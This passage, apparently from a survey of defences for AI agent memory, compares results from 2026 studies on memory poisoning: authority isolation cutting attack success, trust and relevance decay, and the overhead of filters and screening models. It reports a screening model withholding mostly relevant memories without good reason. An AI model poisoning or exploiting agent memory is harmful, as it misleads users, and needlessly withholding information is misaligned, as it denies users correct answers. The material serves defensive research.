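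| *SAFE-Mem* | 0% | 2.0% |
| *SAFE-Mem* without the limit on authority | 44.4% | 2.0% |

The second row gives some direct evidence that isolation stops this attack, and it also measures the downside. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 30 test questions, so the true attack rates could be several points above zero. With *SAFE-Mem*, the agent was still misled into writing code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of questions, but a final check blocked the code from running. An agent that answers questions without calling a tool would not have that check.

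### Separate clocks for trust and relevance

A fact can become outdated without its source becoming less reliable. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherits a memory from an archived document, which a newer document later replaces. The memory's content is then out of date, but the link to its source is still correct. Similarly, last year's expense limit is outdated, but it still came from the finance team. Conversely, if the company discovers that somebody stole a finance account yesterday, this morning's note from that account is recent but no longer trustworthy.

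A single clock treats these cases alike. If trust itself had a 30-day half-life, the trust of the finance team's true note would fall from 0.7 to about 0.09 after 90 days. A day-old web page that started with a trust of only 0.1 would then count as more trustworthy than the note, and could even retire it under the supersession rule.

Relevance should therefore fade at a rate that suits the type of fact, which isn't always easy to determine. In *Ground Truth First*, 75% of the facts tested fell into the expected class for how quickly they change. Trust should change with new evidence about the source. Bhardwaj's score for each writer changes with the writer's observed behaviour, not with the passage of time.

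*When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes scoring each memory by counting how many tasks succeeded and how many failed after the system retrieved it. Over 3,000 simulated tasks, the scores of stale memories fell to 0.17, while those of specialised but useful ones stayed at 0.77. This could help keep a rarely used true note from fading. But the score measures association, not cause, and a false expense limit might look successful for months if every inflated claim went through without trouble.

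### What defences cost when nobody attacks

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four simple defences on ordinary conversations with no attacker. The test used five conversations and 255 questions, with three runs for each defence. The same model ran the agent and the defences that needed a model.

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for known attack phrases | 0% | Nothing |
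| Check on the source | 0% | Nothing |
| Model that screens each message before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model that screens each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of memories |

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The accuracy results also did not show that the model screening retrieved memories was withholding some without good reason. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a check of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for only two. In 26 cases the memory was relevant to the question, though the agent went from a right answer to a wrong one in only three. The model saw each memory without the question or the original message, so it had little context for judging it.

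The source check didn't reduce recall because the conversations didn't record where messages came from. The software treated every message as the user's own, so the check could never block anything. This result therefore can't show how source rules affect recall in general. When outside sources contain useful facts, such rules can reduce recall severely, as the fall to 9.6% under Louck's design suggests.

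Better-designed rules still lower accuracy on ordinary conversations. *SAFE-Mem* raised it from 50.2% to 61.3% with GPT-5.6-terra, but the gain came from a richer memory that also keeps people's original wording. The same memory without the authority rules reached 64.9%, so the rules lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points.
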